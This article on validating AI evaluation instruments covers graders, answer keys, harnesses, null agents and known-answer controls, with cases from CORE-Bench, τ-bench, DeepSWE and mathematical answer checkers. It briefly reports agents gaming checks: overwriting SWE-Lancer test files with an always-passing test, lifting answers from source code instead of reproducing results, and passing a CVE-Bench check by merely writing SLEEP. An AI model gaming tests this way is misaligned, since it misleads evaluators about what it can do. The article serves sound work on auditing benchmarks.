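# Validating the Measuring Instrument in AI Evaluation: Harnesses, Graders and LLM Judges

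## What the measuring instrument is and why it needs its own test

An AI evaluation gives an AI system a set of tasks and scores what it does. Developers use these scores to compare models, and companies and governments use them to judge what a model can do and whether it is safe to release. The measuring instrument consists of the tasks, a record of the right answers, the software that runs the test, the computing environment, and a procedure that marks each output as a pass or a fail. A fault in any of these can make the score wrong, and readers can't detect the error from the score alone.

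CORE-Bench Hard is a well-documented example. It tests whether AI agents, models that act through software tools over many steps, can reproduce the results of published scientific papers. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) draws its tasks from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine, and sets aside 45 of those papers for testing. At the Hard level, the agent receives a paper's code, data and README file, and has to install the right software, work out how to run the code, and answer questions about the output.

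In late November 2025 the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton project that runs many models on common benchmarks, published a CORE-Bench score of 42% for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5. Within days Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, told the HAL team that the model did far better with different software around it, and that some of the grading was wrong. The team spent three days checking, and on 3 December Sayash Kapoor reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that the same model scored 78% with the new software, and 95% once the team had regraded eight tasks by hand and removed one.

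### What was wrong with the grading

To build the answer key, Siegel and colleagues ran each paper's code three times and computed a 95% prediction interval from the results, a range in which a further run should fall 95% of the time. With a mean x̄ and a standard deviation s from n runs, the interval is

x̄ ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n)

where t is the 97.5th percentile of Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For three runs t is about 4.30, and the interval reaches about 4.97 standard deviations either side of the mean. If the runs give 96.1, 96.2 and 96.3, the grader accepts anything from about 95.7 to 96.7. If all three give 96.124991, then s is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point.

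An agent that reports 96.12 then fails, much like an example in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The method allowed for random variation between runs but not for rounding. All but 17 of the benchmark's 181 questions had answers that do not vary, so the grader in effect required an exact match whenever such an answer was a number. Exact matching is also the most common way to grade a language model. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 81.3% used it, alone or with other metrics.

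Other tasks had questions with more than one defensible answer. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe several in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, a follow-up from the benchmark's maintainers. One question asked for the best accuracy on a test dataset without making clear which dataset. Another asked for the colour of a line that appears in two plots, in a different colour each time. In a third case, the results gave the same accuracy unrounded in a text file and rounded in a figure. The answer key used the rounded value, so an agent that copied the unrounded one failed. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in their own audit, *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, where an agent that answered "light blue" failed because the answer key had "blue".

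The task that the team removed was impossible. The paper's code downloads a dataset from a web address that no longer works.

### How much was scaffold and how much was grading

A scaffold is the software, including tools, prompts and a control loop, that lets a model act as an agent. HAL's first run used a scaffold called CORE-Agent, and Carlini used Anthropic's Claude Code. The percentages on the project's leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, convert to whole tasks as follows.

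| Score | Tasks passed | Scaffold | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42.2% | 19 of 45 | CORE-Agent | original |
| 77.8% | 35 of 45 | Claude Code | original |
| 95.5% | 42 of 44 | Claude Code | eight tasks regraded by hand, one removed |

The scaffold accounts for about 36 of the 53 points gained and the grading for about 18. Dropping the impossible task changed the score by at most two points. Anthropic's short account lists the grading faults first and then gives the whole jump from 42% to 95%, so a reader could easily overestimate the effect of the grading.

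The two gains also differ in kind, because a new scaffold changes the system being measured and a new grading rule changes how it is measured. Grading errors aside, 42% may have been a fair score for Opus 4.5 running in CORE-Agent, but it was a mistake to read it as a score for the model alone. Which scaffold works better also depends on the model. The older Opus 4.1 scored almost ten points higher with CORE-Agent than with Claude Code, whereas Sonnet 4.5 rose from 44% with CORE-Agent to 62% with Claude Code. The HAL team could not explain the difference, but suggested that the newer models might be tuned to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions might help weaker models and hinder stronger ones.

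Even the split of 36 and 18 is rough, because the December announcement regraded only the Claude Code run. If some of CORE-Agent's correct answers were also marked wrong, the true gap between the scaffolds was different. Nadgir and colleagues later ran Opus 4.5 on a corrected version of the benchmark with 39 tasks. It scored 82.1% with CORE-Agent and 89.7% with Claude Code, a difference of three tasks. Because they had changed the tasks, the grading rules and some run settings, these results don't show how much of the original gap was real, but they are a good reason not to treat 36 points as a fixed property of the scaffold.

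### One trial, from task text to score

A trial is one attempt at one task. Suppose the task asks for the test accuracy of a neural network after its tenth pass through the training data. In Siegel and colleagues' set-up, a controlling program starts a fresh virtual machine, copies the paper's files and the agent's code onto it, and launches the agent. The agent reads the task text, installs libraries, runs the training script, finds the accuracy and writes it to report.json. The controlling program downloads that file, deletes the machine and compares each entry with the recorded answer. The agent passes the task only if it answers every question correctly, and its score is the share of tasks it passes.

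The **harness** is the controlling program. It sets up tasks, runs the model on them, records what happens, calls the grader and adds up the results. The transcript is its record of a trial, including every command and reply. The environment is the virtual machine, with its files, libraries and network access. The **answer key** is the set of recorded correct answers or reference solutions used to grade outputs. The **grader** is whatever assigns a verdict to one output. In CORE-Bench it is a short comparison program; elsewhere it may be a suite of software tests, a second language model or a person. The instrument consists of the tasks, answer key, harness, environment and grader. The scaffold belongs with the model, as part of what the instrument measures, though usage varies and Anthropic also calls the scaffold an "agent harness".

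The faults in CORE-Bench Hard were in different parts of the benchmark. The rounding problem was in the grader, the unnamed dataset in the task text, and the dead link in the environment. Nadgir and colleagues also found an error in the answer key, which gave the lowest value on an axis when the question asked for the highest. All of these faults appeared in the results as the agent failing the task.

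### Verdicts and the truth

A grader can make two kinds of error. A **false fail** is a correct output that the grader rejects, and a **false pass** is a wrong or incomplete output that it accepts. The table uses invented numbers to compare a grader's verdicts with the correct ones for 100 outputs.

| | Output is correct | Output is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes it | 48 | 4 (false passes) | 52 |
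| Grader fails it | 12 (false fails) | 36 | 48 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The model solved 60 of the 100 tasks, but its published score would be 52%. The grader's sensitivity, the share of correct outputs that it passes, is 48 out of 60, or 80%. Its specificity, the share of wrong outputs that it rejects, is 36 out of 40, or 90%. An evaluator who has trustworthy estimates of both rates can correct the score, but cannot work out either rate from the published 52% alone.

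Errors can also cancel. If the same grader passed 12 wrong outputs instead of 4, the score would be 60%, which is correct, even though 24 of the 100 verdicts would be wrong. At the same error rates, a weaker model that solves only 20 tasks would score 40%, twice its true rate, because the grader would pass 16 correct outputs and 24 wrong ones. A plausible score for one model is therefore weak evidence that the instrument will work for the next.

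In the CORE-Bench case, false fails made up most of the results that people examined. Opus 4.5 with Claude Code failed ten tasks under the original grading, and the counts imply that at least seven of those were false fails. False passes drew less attention because the HAL team mainly checked the tasks that remained unsolved. Nadgir and colleagues later checked for both. They found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks, and 20 tasks (including four of those 15) where an agent could get the answer from an existing file, or almost as easily by other means, without reproducing anything.

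One of these tasks told the agent to run three scripts and report the labels of two lines in the final plot. Mohl and colleagues show that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, took the labels from the plotting script's source code without running any of the three scripts. The labels were right, but the agent had not done the reproduction they were supposed to prove. Siegel and colleagues had tried to prevent this by giving every task at least one question that an agent could not guess, but that did not stop an agent from finding the answer in the code. The 95% score was therefore corrected mainly for errors that had lowered it, and some of the passes it includes may not be reproductions.

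### Why the evidence has to come from outside the score

Nobody can tell from a score alone whether the model or the instrument failed. A model can score low because it is weak or because the grader rejects its correct answers, and it can score high because it is capable or because the task's files contain the answer. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails a task in every one of many trials, the task is more often broken than too hard. But that inference relies on an assumption about how capable the model is, which is what the evaluation was meant to find out.

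Better evidence comes from known-answer controls, which are inputs whose correct verdict is known independently of the model under test. The instrument should report the property of interest in a positive control, where it is present, and not in a negative control, where it is absent. On a benchmark of solvable tasks, for example, a correct solution should pass and a program that does nothing should fail. But in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that an agent returning empty responses scored 38% on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark.

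A grader needs to be tested on answers that are independent of the ones used to build it. If the CORE-Bench team had tested its grader on the results of its own three runs, every result would have passed, because a prediction interval computed this way from three values always contains them. The test would therefore have shown nothing about whether the grader accepts other correct answers. A useful control would have been a correct answer from somewhere else, such as a fourth run on another machine, or the same number rounded the way a person might write it. Nadgir and colleagues give two cases of this kind. For one task, the three original runs agreed, and the variation appeared only after two more runs. For another, the answer depends on whether the code runs under an old or a recent version of Python.

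Three terms from the science of measurement help to distinguish the activities involved. **Measurement** is using the instrument on the thing of interest, as when HAL ran Opus 4.5 and recorded 42%. **Calibration** is comparing the instrument's readings with trusted reference values, then adjusting the instrument or the readings. (Machine-learning researchers also use the word for how well a model's stated confidence matches its success rate.) **Validation** is gathering evidence that the instrument is good enough for a stated use.

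Nadgir and colleagues adjusted their grader after comparing its verdicts with the transcripts. They widened the intervals by a small numerical tolerance, accepted unrounded answers where the key held a rounded one, and listed alternative answers for the ambiguous questions. Adjustments like these also need checking. The tolerance, for example, was the default setting of a standard numerical library. For a value near 96 it is about 0.001, which is too small on its own to admit 96.12 in place of 96.124991.

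Validation depends on how the results will be used, because an error rate that is harmless for one purpose can be unacceptable for another. A grader that wrongly fails one task in 39 will still separate a model that scores 40% from one that scores 80%. But on the corrected CORE-Bench, the best agent scored 100% and the next four tied at 97.4%, which is one failed task each, so a single false fail could decide which agent comes first. Evaluators have no settled routine for this kind of validation. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance that was open until March 2026, the US standards institute NIST described consistent practices for valid AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

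### Right verdicts and the right tasks

Even if an instrument grades every task correctly, the tasks may not represent the ability people care about. This is a question of **construct validity**, which Bean and colleagues define as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the target phenomenon. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers had to measure things they couldn't observe directly, such as personality. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) takes two of its criteria from a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. The first, convergent validity, is that scores on tests of the same ability should agree with one another. The second, discriminant validity, is that the pattern of correlations should separate that ability from others.

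CORE-Bench has weaknesses of this sort that fixing its grader would not remove. Its papers come from CodeOcean, a site that hosts code in packages built to run, and *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) objects that this selects for work that is already reproducible. Siegel and colleagues had already explained that they were measuring whether agents can reproduce the output of a paper's code, so they saw no need for papers whose code does not work. That reply is fair for the narrower ability, but it does not help a journal editor who wants to know how an agent would handle an ordinary submission. Kapoor concedes in the announcement that real work may be harder, since the benchmark includes only code that runs in under 45 minutes and asks only for selected results.

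Zhu and colleagues make a similar distinction between outcome validity (a positive result truly indicates success on the task) and task validity (an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the target ability). Of the ten agent benchmarks they assessed, seven had flaws in outcome validity and seven in task validity. They draw the line slightly differently, counting leaked answers and impossible tasks under task validity, though these are also faults of the instrument and known-answer controls can expose many of them. A control cannot settle whether papers from CodeOcean represent science at large. Validating the instrument means establishing that its verdicts are right. A study of construct validity has to start there, because scores full of false fails cannot show what the tasks have in common with anything else.

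Controls are much older than AI evaluation. A laboratory that tests samples for a virus also tests one sample known to contain it and one known to be free of it. If the first comes back negative, the laboratory cannot trust the other negative results from that batch. Cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data, run a similar check called a known-answer self-test. The module runs its algorithm on a fixed input and compares the output with a stored correct value. If the two differ, the module does not operate.

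## Running known answers through the harness

An evaluation team can test a benchmark before running any models on it, using the same machines and grader it will later use for the models. For a full check, the team runs the reference solutions, then agents that do nothing or act at random, then deliberately wrong solutions, and repeats every run.

### The procedure

The team begins with the reference solutions. The harness puts each one where an agent's work would go, and the grader should pass it. If one fails, parts of the task are inconsistent with each other. The solution may be wrong, the tests may check for something different, the environment may have changed since the task was built, or the time and memory limits may be too tight. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, repaired 28 of its 89 tasks. Nine of the 28 relied on outside resources that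 had since changed. Another eight had limits too tight for at least one valid approach, either the reference solution or one from a frontier model, to finish consistently.

The next check is a null agent, which returns an empty answer or stops at once and should score zero. A random agent, which picks among the permitted answers, should score at chance. With m options per question, chance is p = 1/m, and over n questions the score has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For 200 questions with four options each, the expected score is 25% with a standard error of about 3 points, so a score between 19% and 31% is consistent with chance. A score of 40% would suggest that the grader accepts more than one option for some questions. An agent that always picks the same option is also worth running, because it can reveal an unbalanced answer key. If A is correct for half the questions, answering A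 every time scores 50%, while random guessing still scores 25%.

The easiest way to make wrong solutions is to damage correct ones, for example by deleting one of the changes that a software patch needs or changing a number by one. Someone has to confirm that each damaged version is wrong, since some deletions make no difference. Every version confirmed wrong should then fail. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) found that 28.5% of a sample of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software bug reports, had tests weak enough to let a wrong patch through.

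Repeating the runs exposes verdicts that change when nothing else has. Programmers call a test with this fault flaky. If a correct solution fails a share q of the time, the chance of seeing at least one failure in k runs is

1 − (1 − q)^k

If a test wrongly fails one run in ten, three runs have only a 27% chance of revealing the problem, and it takes 29 runs to reach 95%. Some repeats should run alone and others alongside many tasks, because a slow or crowded machine can also change a verdict. Zhu and colleagues found fixed time limits, which create this risk, in the tests of SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs.

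| Surprising result | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| Every reference solution fails | The harness or the machine it runs on |
| One reference solution always fails | That task's tests, solution, environment or limits |
| A reference solution fails only when other tasks run alongside it | Shortage of memory, processor time or network capacity |
| A reference solution passes on some runs and fails on others under the same conditions | A flaky test, or randomness in the task |
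| The null agent passes a task | A task whose expected result is "no change" or an empty answer |
| The random agent beats chance | A grader that accepts too many answers |
| A wrong solution passes | Tests with gaps, or a comparison that is too loose |
| Every solution passes, right or wrong | A grader that never runs the tests, or a shortcut that all the tasks share |

### The DeepSWE audit

The reference-solution check is cheap, but its results are easy to misread. On 26 May 2026, Datacurve released DeepSWE, a coding benchmark of 113 tasks its developers wrote from scratch. The tasks span 91 open-source projects in five programming languages, according to the research group Epoch AI. Each task has a reference solution and a hidden set of tests. By the end of the month Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, had run every reference solution against its own tests. This took less than an hour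 on one rented machine and cost less than a dollar, because it didn't involve running a model.

On the first attempt, all 113 tasks failed. Kim checked the auditor's setup before blaming the benchmark and found the fault there. The harness starts each task's isolated environment with Docker Compose, a plugin for the container software Docker, but the machine had Docker without the plugin. Every task stopped with an error before its tests could run, and the harness scored it zero.

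When every reference solution fails, the cause is probably a shared fault, because separate faults are very unlikely to break them all. Even on the very pessimistic assumption that each solution had an independent 50% chance of being broken, the probability that all 113 would fail is 0.5^113, or about 1 in 10³⁴, whereas one missing plugin would make them all fail every time. The same reasoning applies to smaller groups. If all the Go tasks failed and all the Python tasks passed, the likely cause would be the Go installation.

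Kim installed the plugin, added a check that would make it obvious if the plugin was missing, and ran the solutions again. This time all but four passed: langchain-request-coalescing, narwhals-rolling-window-suite, prometheus-transactional-reload-status and skrub-duration-encoding. Kim reran each one alone, to rule out competition for the machine's resources, and each failed again. The cause could still be a broken task, a flaky test or a change in the environment, and Kim did not choose between them. A test that is only rarely flaky is unlikely to fail twice in a row, but one that fails half the time will do so in one case out of four.

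If no correct solution can pass those four tasks, a perfect agent would score 109 out of 113, or 96.5%. Kim's result does not prove this, because a reference solution may be wrong and a better one could pass, and a perfect agent would sometimes pass a flaky test. The effect on the published scores was small. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 70% on the original version, and removing four tasks that it could not pass would raise that to 72.6%. If the tasks were impossible for everyone, all the other scores would rise in the same proportion and the ranking would stay the same. The cap would matter more for later models, because an agent stuck at 96.5% would seem to have four hard problems left to solve.

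Datacurve does not appear to have answered Kim directly. Its announcement of a June revision, *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), reports that the company fixed "dependency drift" and removed flaky tests on some tasks. Those repairs match two of Kim's three possible causes, but the list of changes does not identify the tasks, so the cause of the four failures is still unresolved. An ordinary run would not have exposed these failures. According to the task description on Datacurve's *DeepSWE* page, the grader never uses the reference patch, which exists only so that reviewers can spot-check a task.

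A team that finds tasks like these can leave them out and report the new total. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI runs only the 484 of that benchmark's 500 tasks that it has validated on its own infrastructure.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Kim recommended that developers run the reference solutions before they release a benchmark. Zhu and colleagues had included similar checks in their Agentic Benchmark Checklist in 2025. They surveyed the benchmarks that eight AI companies used between January 2024 and March 2025, along with prize-winning academic ones, and chose 17 that test agents from a list of 78. They based the checklist on good practice in those 17, faults that other researchers had reported, advice from software testing, and their own experience building benchmarks. The published form, UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1*, has 43 items: 20 on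 outcome validity, 10 on task validity and 13 on reporting.

Task validity means that success at the task corresponds to having the ability being tested, and outcome validity means that the grader's verdict corresponds to success. Known-answer controls mostly test outcome validity, by checking whether the grader passes reference solutions and fails wrong ones.

Zhu and colleagues then assessed ten of the benchmarks, giving a benchmark one point for each applicable item it satisfied. The companion website by Zhu, Jin and colleagues, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, gives the scores as percentages. The overall score is the mean of the other three.

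| Benchmark | What agents do | Outcome validity | Task validity | Reporting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | Machine-learning engineering | 100 | 90 | 92.3 | 94.1 |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity challenges | 100 | 100 | 69.2 | 89.7 |
| GAIA | General assistant tasks | 100 | 60 | 53.8 | 71.3 |
| τ-bench | Customer service | 50 | 100 | 46.2 | 65.4 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 66.7 | 80 | 46.2 | 64.3 |
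| SWE-Lancer | Freelance programming | 50 | 80 | 53.8 | 61.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported bugs | 50 | 100 | 30.8 | 60.3 |
| BIRD | Writing database queries | 50 | 60 | 46.2 | 52.1 |
| WebArena | Using websites | 50 | 40 | 46.2 | 45.4 |
| KernelBench | Writing code for graphics processors | 0 | 80 | 53.8 | 44.6 |

These percentages are coarse, and they don't measure how wrong a benchmark's results are. SWE-bench Verified and τ-bench both score 50% for outcome validity, but the first score is based on two items and the second on eight. τ-bench also gets full marks for task validity, including the item on faults that an agent could exploit, even though an agent that does nothing can pass more than a third of its airline tasks. Zhu and colleagues use that result in their introduction as an example of poor task validity, but they count it against outcome validity in their scoring sheet.

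The item-by-item scores also show how rarely developers had published controls. Six of the ten benchmarks earned the point for including a solver or reference solutions that cover every task. Only GAIA earned the point for reporting how a trivial agent performs, and it used a search engine as that agent. Six is a generous count, because SWE-bench Verified earned its point for having the original programmers' fixes, which could serve as reference solutions. DeepSWE also had reference solutions for all 113 tasks, but four of those solutions failed.

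The checklist was more useful when Zhu and colleagues used it to repair a benchmark. CVE-Bench, which several of them had helped to build, tests whether agents can attack web applications. In trial runs, agents consistently passed one type of attack, which suggested a fault. The attack was supposed to make the application contact a forbidden server, but agents could reach that server themselves from the same network. Blocking the direct route cut success rates by 10%. In another attack, an agent had to make a database pause by running the command SLEEP. The grader only checked that the word appeared in the database log, so agents could pass without causing a pause, which inflated scores by 32.5%. A query that contains the command but never executes it would have been a simple wrong-solution control for that fault.

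### An agent that does nothing on τ-bench

The AI company Sierra launched τ-bench in June 2024. In it, an agent talks with a simulated customer, follows a written company policy, and uses software tools to look up and change bookings or orders. The grader compares the final state of the database with the expected state and, for some tasks, checks the agent's replies for required text.

In some tasks the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should check the ticket and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. If the task also requires no text, an agent that stops immediately gets the same verdict as one that handled the request properly. Zhu and colleagues' null agent scored 38% (19 of 50) on the airline tasks this way. It also passed 6% of the retail tasks. A real agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline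 tasks, three points below the null agent. Another trivial agent, which printed out the entire database, scored 40% on airline and 9.6% on retail, because a few tasks required short pieces of text that appear somewhere in the data.

τ-bench also has a reliability measure, pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. It favours the null agent further. A real agent that passes every task four times out of five would score 80% on one attempt, but 0.8⁴, or 41%, on four. The null agent behaves identically every time and scores 38% for any k.

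Subtracting 38 points from every airline score would be a mistake, even though Zhu and colleagues describe performance as overestimated by 38%, because an agent that reads the ticket rules and correctly refuses has earned its pass. However, an agent that does nothing gets the same verdict. A score of 35% could in principle come entirely from the 19 tasks that the null agent passes, so a report would be more informative if it gave separate results for those tasks and for the 31 that the null agent fails.

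Later versions corrected many faults in the airline tasks, but none of the published descriptions includes a fix for this one. The Princeton leaderboard HAL lists 24 of the 50 tasks as faulty on its page *τ-bench (airline, original)* and offers the other 26 as a separate benchmark, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Its reasons for exclusion include wrong answer keys, keys that contradict the policy, ambiguous descriptions and impossible dates. A task in which the right response is to refuse could have none of these problems and stay in. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announcement describes a broader set of corrections, many of them from an audit by Amazon, and tighter evaluation criteria, but does not mention whether an agent that does nothing now fails. A wiki entry, systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, dates 𝜏³-Bench to March 2026 and notes that the maintainers have marked the original code as outdated.

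Developers could fix this directly by having the grader check for evidence of the work, such as a lookup of the booking and a reply that gives the right reason for refusing. They could also pair each refusal task with a nearly identical one in which the policy allows the request, and give credit only for getting both right, so that a null agent would fail every pair. Running a null agent on the current version would show whether Sierra's tighter criteria have already fixed the problem.

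### Checkers for mathematical answers

Mathematics benchmarks usually rely on a short program that extracts a model's final answer and checks whether it equals the recorded one. The reference-solution test for these checkers submits each recorded answer as if a model had written it. An evaluation guide from the AI company Hugging Face had reported that one standard harness accepted only about 94% of its own correct answers, and attributed the rest to trouble reading LaTeX, the notation used to typeset formulas. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) investigates which correct answers such programs wrongly reject.

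Xin rewrote 4,990 recorded answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or writing a fraction as a decimal. Each rewritten answer is correct by construction, so any rejection is a proven false fail and nobody has to judge it. Xin also made changes that alter the meaning, so that accepting one of those answers is a proven false pass. Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. The test used 43 kinds of change and four checkers, and produced 307,420 verdicts.

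| Checker | Correct variants accepted | Variants that received any verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project | 95.2% | 100% |
| Three-stage reference checker | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 100% |

Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures in the default version of Math-Verify, a Hugging Face library, while difficult LaTeX caused few. For example, the program accepted one half written as a LaTeX fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop.

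The three-stage checker had a different problem, which was that it crashed or ran out of time on 12.7% of the correct variants. It accepted all the rest. A harness that records a crash as a zero hides the difference between a crash and a rejection, as happened when Kim's machine lacked a plugin. Counting crashes as rejections can also make a checker look better than it is, because a checker that crashes on every wrong answer appears to reject them all. Xin therefore recommends reporting how often a checker returns a verdict as well as how often the verdict is right.

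The 41-point spread between the checkers calls for some caution. Xin describes the inputs as identical, but scored each checker only on the formats it was meant to handle, so the totals ranged from 22,953 variants to 31,266. Xin also wrote 2,000 of the original answers for the study. Without those, acceptance ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the top two checkers swapped places. The figures show that the choice of checker, and even of its settings, can change a score. They can't be used to estimate how many correct answers a benchmark loses, because models don't produce all these variants equally often.

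The false passes came from the three-stage checker. It first compares the two answers as text, then as numbers with a relative tolerance of 0.0001, and then as algebraic expressions. At the numerical stage it accepts an answer a in place of the correct answer g whenever

|a − g| ≤ 0.0001 × |g|

The permitted error grows with the size of the answer.

| Correct answer | Permitted error | Submitted answer | Verdict |
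|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 5,001 | Fail |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,001 | Pass |
| 250,000 | 25 | 250,020 | Pass |

An answer that is wrong by one therefore passes when the correct answer is 10,000 or more. In Xin's test, the checker rejected all 1,081 such answers below 10,000 and accepted all 206 at or above it, so the average false-pass rate of 16% describes neither group. The tolerance may be sensible for a physical measurement, but it is wrong for a problem that asks for an exact count. A safer checker would compare whole numbers exactly. A team that tested this checker only with small numbers would have missed the fault.

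The other three checkers rejected every answer that was off by one, so the result is a warning about a common design choice more than evidence of a widespread error. The result matters beyond benchmarks because developers also use such checkers to reward models during training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of that practice, argues that the checkers' errors become part of the model's behaviour.

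### Correct work that the controls miss

A grader can accept the reference solution and still reject other correct work. In a minor example, Math-Verify accepts the recorded fraction but rejects the version with a full stop. Terminal-Bench's query-optimize task had a more serious problem. Its instructions specified one database language, PostgreSQL, but its tests were written for another, Spark SQL. A reference solution written to satisfy those tests would have passed, while an agent that followed the instructions would have failed.

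The gap is widest for open-ended programming tasks. Datacurve states that DeepSWE's tests accept any solution whose observable behaviour is correct, whatever its internal names or structure. Kim's audit ran only one solution per task, so it could not test that claim. A better test would run a second solution, written by a programmer who had seen the instructions but not the tests or the reference patch. Xin could generate thousands of alternative answers automatically because the rules of algebra guarantee that they are equivalent. No similar rules guarantee that two different patches to a large program are equivalent, so each extra solution requires skilled labour.

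A null agent has a similar limit, since a score of zero shows only that the harness gives no credit for doing nothing. It would miss the flaw that Zhu and colleagues found in SWE-Lancer, where an agent could score 100% without doing any of the jobs by overwriting the test files with one that always passes. Known wrong solutions can reveal more grading errors, but only for the mistakes that someone thought to include. Even for those, if a grader rejects all 30 wrong solutions in a random sample, its false-pass rate r for that kind of solution could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence, the value at which (1 − r)³⁰ = 0.05.

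## Checking the tasks and the answer key

A reference solution that passes its own grader shows that the parts of a task work together, but not that the recorded answer is right. If the key to a history question gives the wrong year for a treaty, the harness will pass that year and fail any model that gives the correct one. To find the error, someone has to check the key against an independent source, such as an expert's judgement, the original document or a fresh calculation.

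### How a task or its key goes wrong

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong) divides faulty questions into those that are ambiguous, those with an incorrect answer key, and those where the grader rejects a correct answer because of its form, such as "4.00" instead of "4".

One question in MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, has a clearly incorrect answer key. It asks how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and gross domestic product (GDP). According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), the key's answer was that both fall. Net exports do fall, but consumption rises by the same amount, so GDP stays the same. A correct key can also become wrong over time. *From Small to Large* (2026), a comparison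 of 12 models on medical questions, includes an audit that classed a few keys as outdated.

Other questions have correct answers that the key omits. *The Shared Word* (2026) tests models on Dutch puzzles that ask for one word to fit three clues. Its authors read through answers marked as wrong and found words that fitted all three clues but were missing from the key. Agents can also find solutions that a task's designers did not foresee. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The loophole gave the customer a better result, but the grader marked the solution as a failure.

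Some tasks leave out information that the solver needs. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026), a study of models' errors on contracts and other texts with their own terminology, reports a question about a manufacturer's duty that depends on a redacted exhibit, and another whose only options were the placeholders A, B, C and D. Anthropic notes that a Terminal-Bench task could require a script without specifying where to save it, while the tests checked only one location. A task can also become impossible after release, as one in CORE-Bench did when its download link stopped working.

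Reviewers need to check that a question and its options are clear before they verify the recorded answer, because an unclear question can't have a correct key. Experts followed this order in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), which produced a partly corrected version of MMLU called MMLU-Redux. Most of the unclear options they found came from errors in extracting the text. Anthropic's rule of thumb for a good task is that two experts working separately would reach the same verdict on an output.

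### Instructions that contradict the grading rule

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human if the model completes it half of the time. Anthropic reports that the instructions for several tasks in METR's suite were to optimise something until it reached a stated score, but the grader required a higher score. Claude models lost credit for following the instructions, while models that ignored the stated goal scored better.

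A grader may require a score above the threshold when the instructions ask only for a score at or above it. Suppose the task is to make a program at least ten times faster. An agent that stops at exactly ten times follows the instructions but fails, while one that continues to fourteen passes. A reference solution that reaches fourteen would also pass, so the usual control of running the reference solution would not expose the contradiction. The right control here is a solution that only just meets the instructions.

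METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) revised the task suite, removing 15 of the original 170 tasks and changing the definitions of 40 more. METR's general reasons were confusing descriptions, scoring errors, and tasks that were easy to pass by exploiting the grader. The paper does not mention the threshold tasks specifically, so this report relies on Anthropic's brief account of how that fault worked.

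### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Theorem-proving benchmarks can grade proofs without an answer key, but their problem statements still need checking. The model writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and Lean's checker verifies every step. The checker is very reliable at deciding whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but it doesn't check whether that statement correctly translates the original problem. If the translation is wrong, even a correct verdict doesn't show whether the model solved the original problem.

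Subtraction is a common source of translation errors. Lean's natural numbers include no negatives, so 2 − 5 equals 0 by definition. The claim "if a − b = 0, then a = b" is true for integers but false if the translator declares a and b as natural numbers, since a = 2 and b = 5 is a counterexample. No model can prove the false version, so every model fails the task.

Translation errors can also give a model credit it hasn't earned. If the assumptions in the formal version contradict each other, for example by describing a triangle that can't exist, any conclusion follows from them, and a model can pass with a short proof that doesn't address the real problem. The formal version may also require only a proof that certain numbers solve an equation, when the original requires finding all the solutions. A model that proves this has done only part of the work, perhaps the easier part.

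Two of these faults have good automatic checks. An auditor can use a prover to try to prove the negation of the statement, or to derive a contradiction from its assumptions alone. If either attempt succeeds, the result is a checked proof that the task is broken. Failure shows little, because the prover may be too weak. An "all solutions" problem with half of its statement missing passes both checks, because what remains is true and consistent, so someone who understands the mathematics has to compare the two versions.

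### Errors in level and errors in rank

The harm from a wrong answer key depends on how the score is used. A wrong key can cause errors in level, which make scores too high or too low, and errors in rank, which put models in the wrong order. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of unpublished problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, shows how large errors in level can be.

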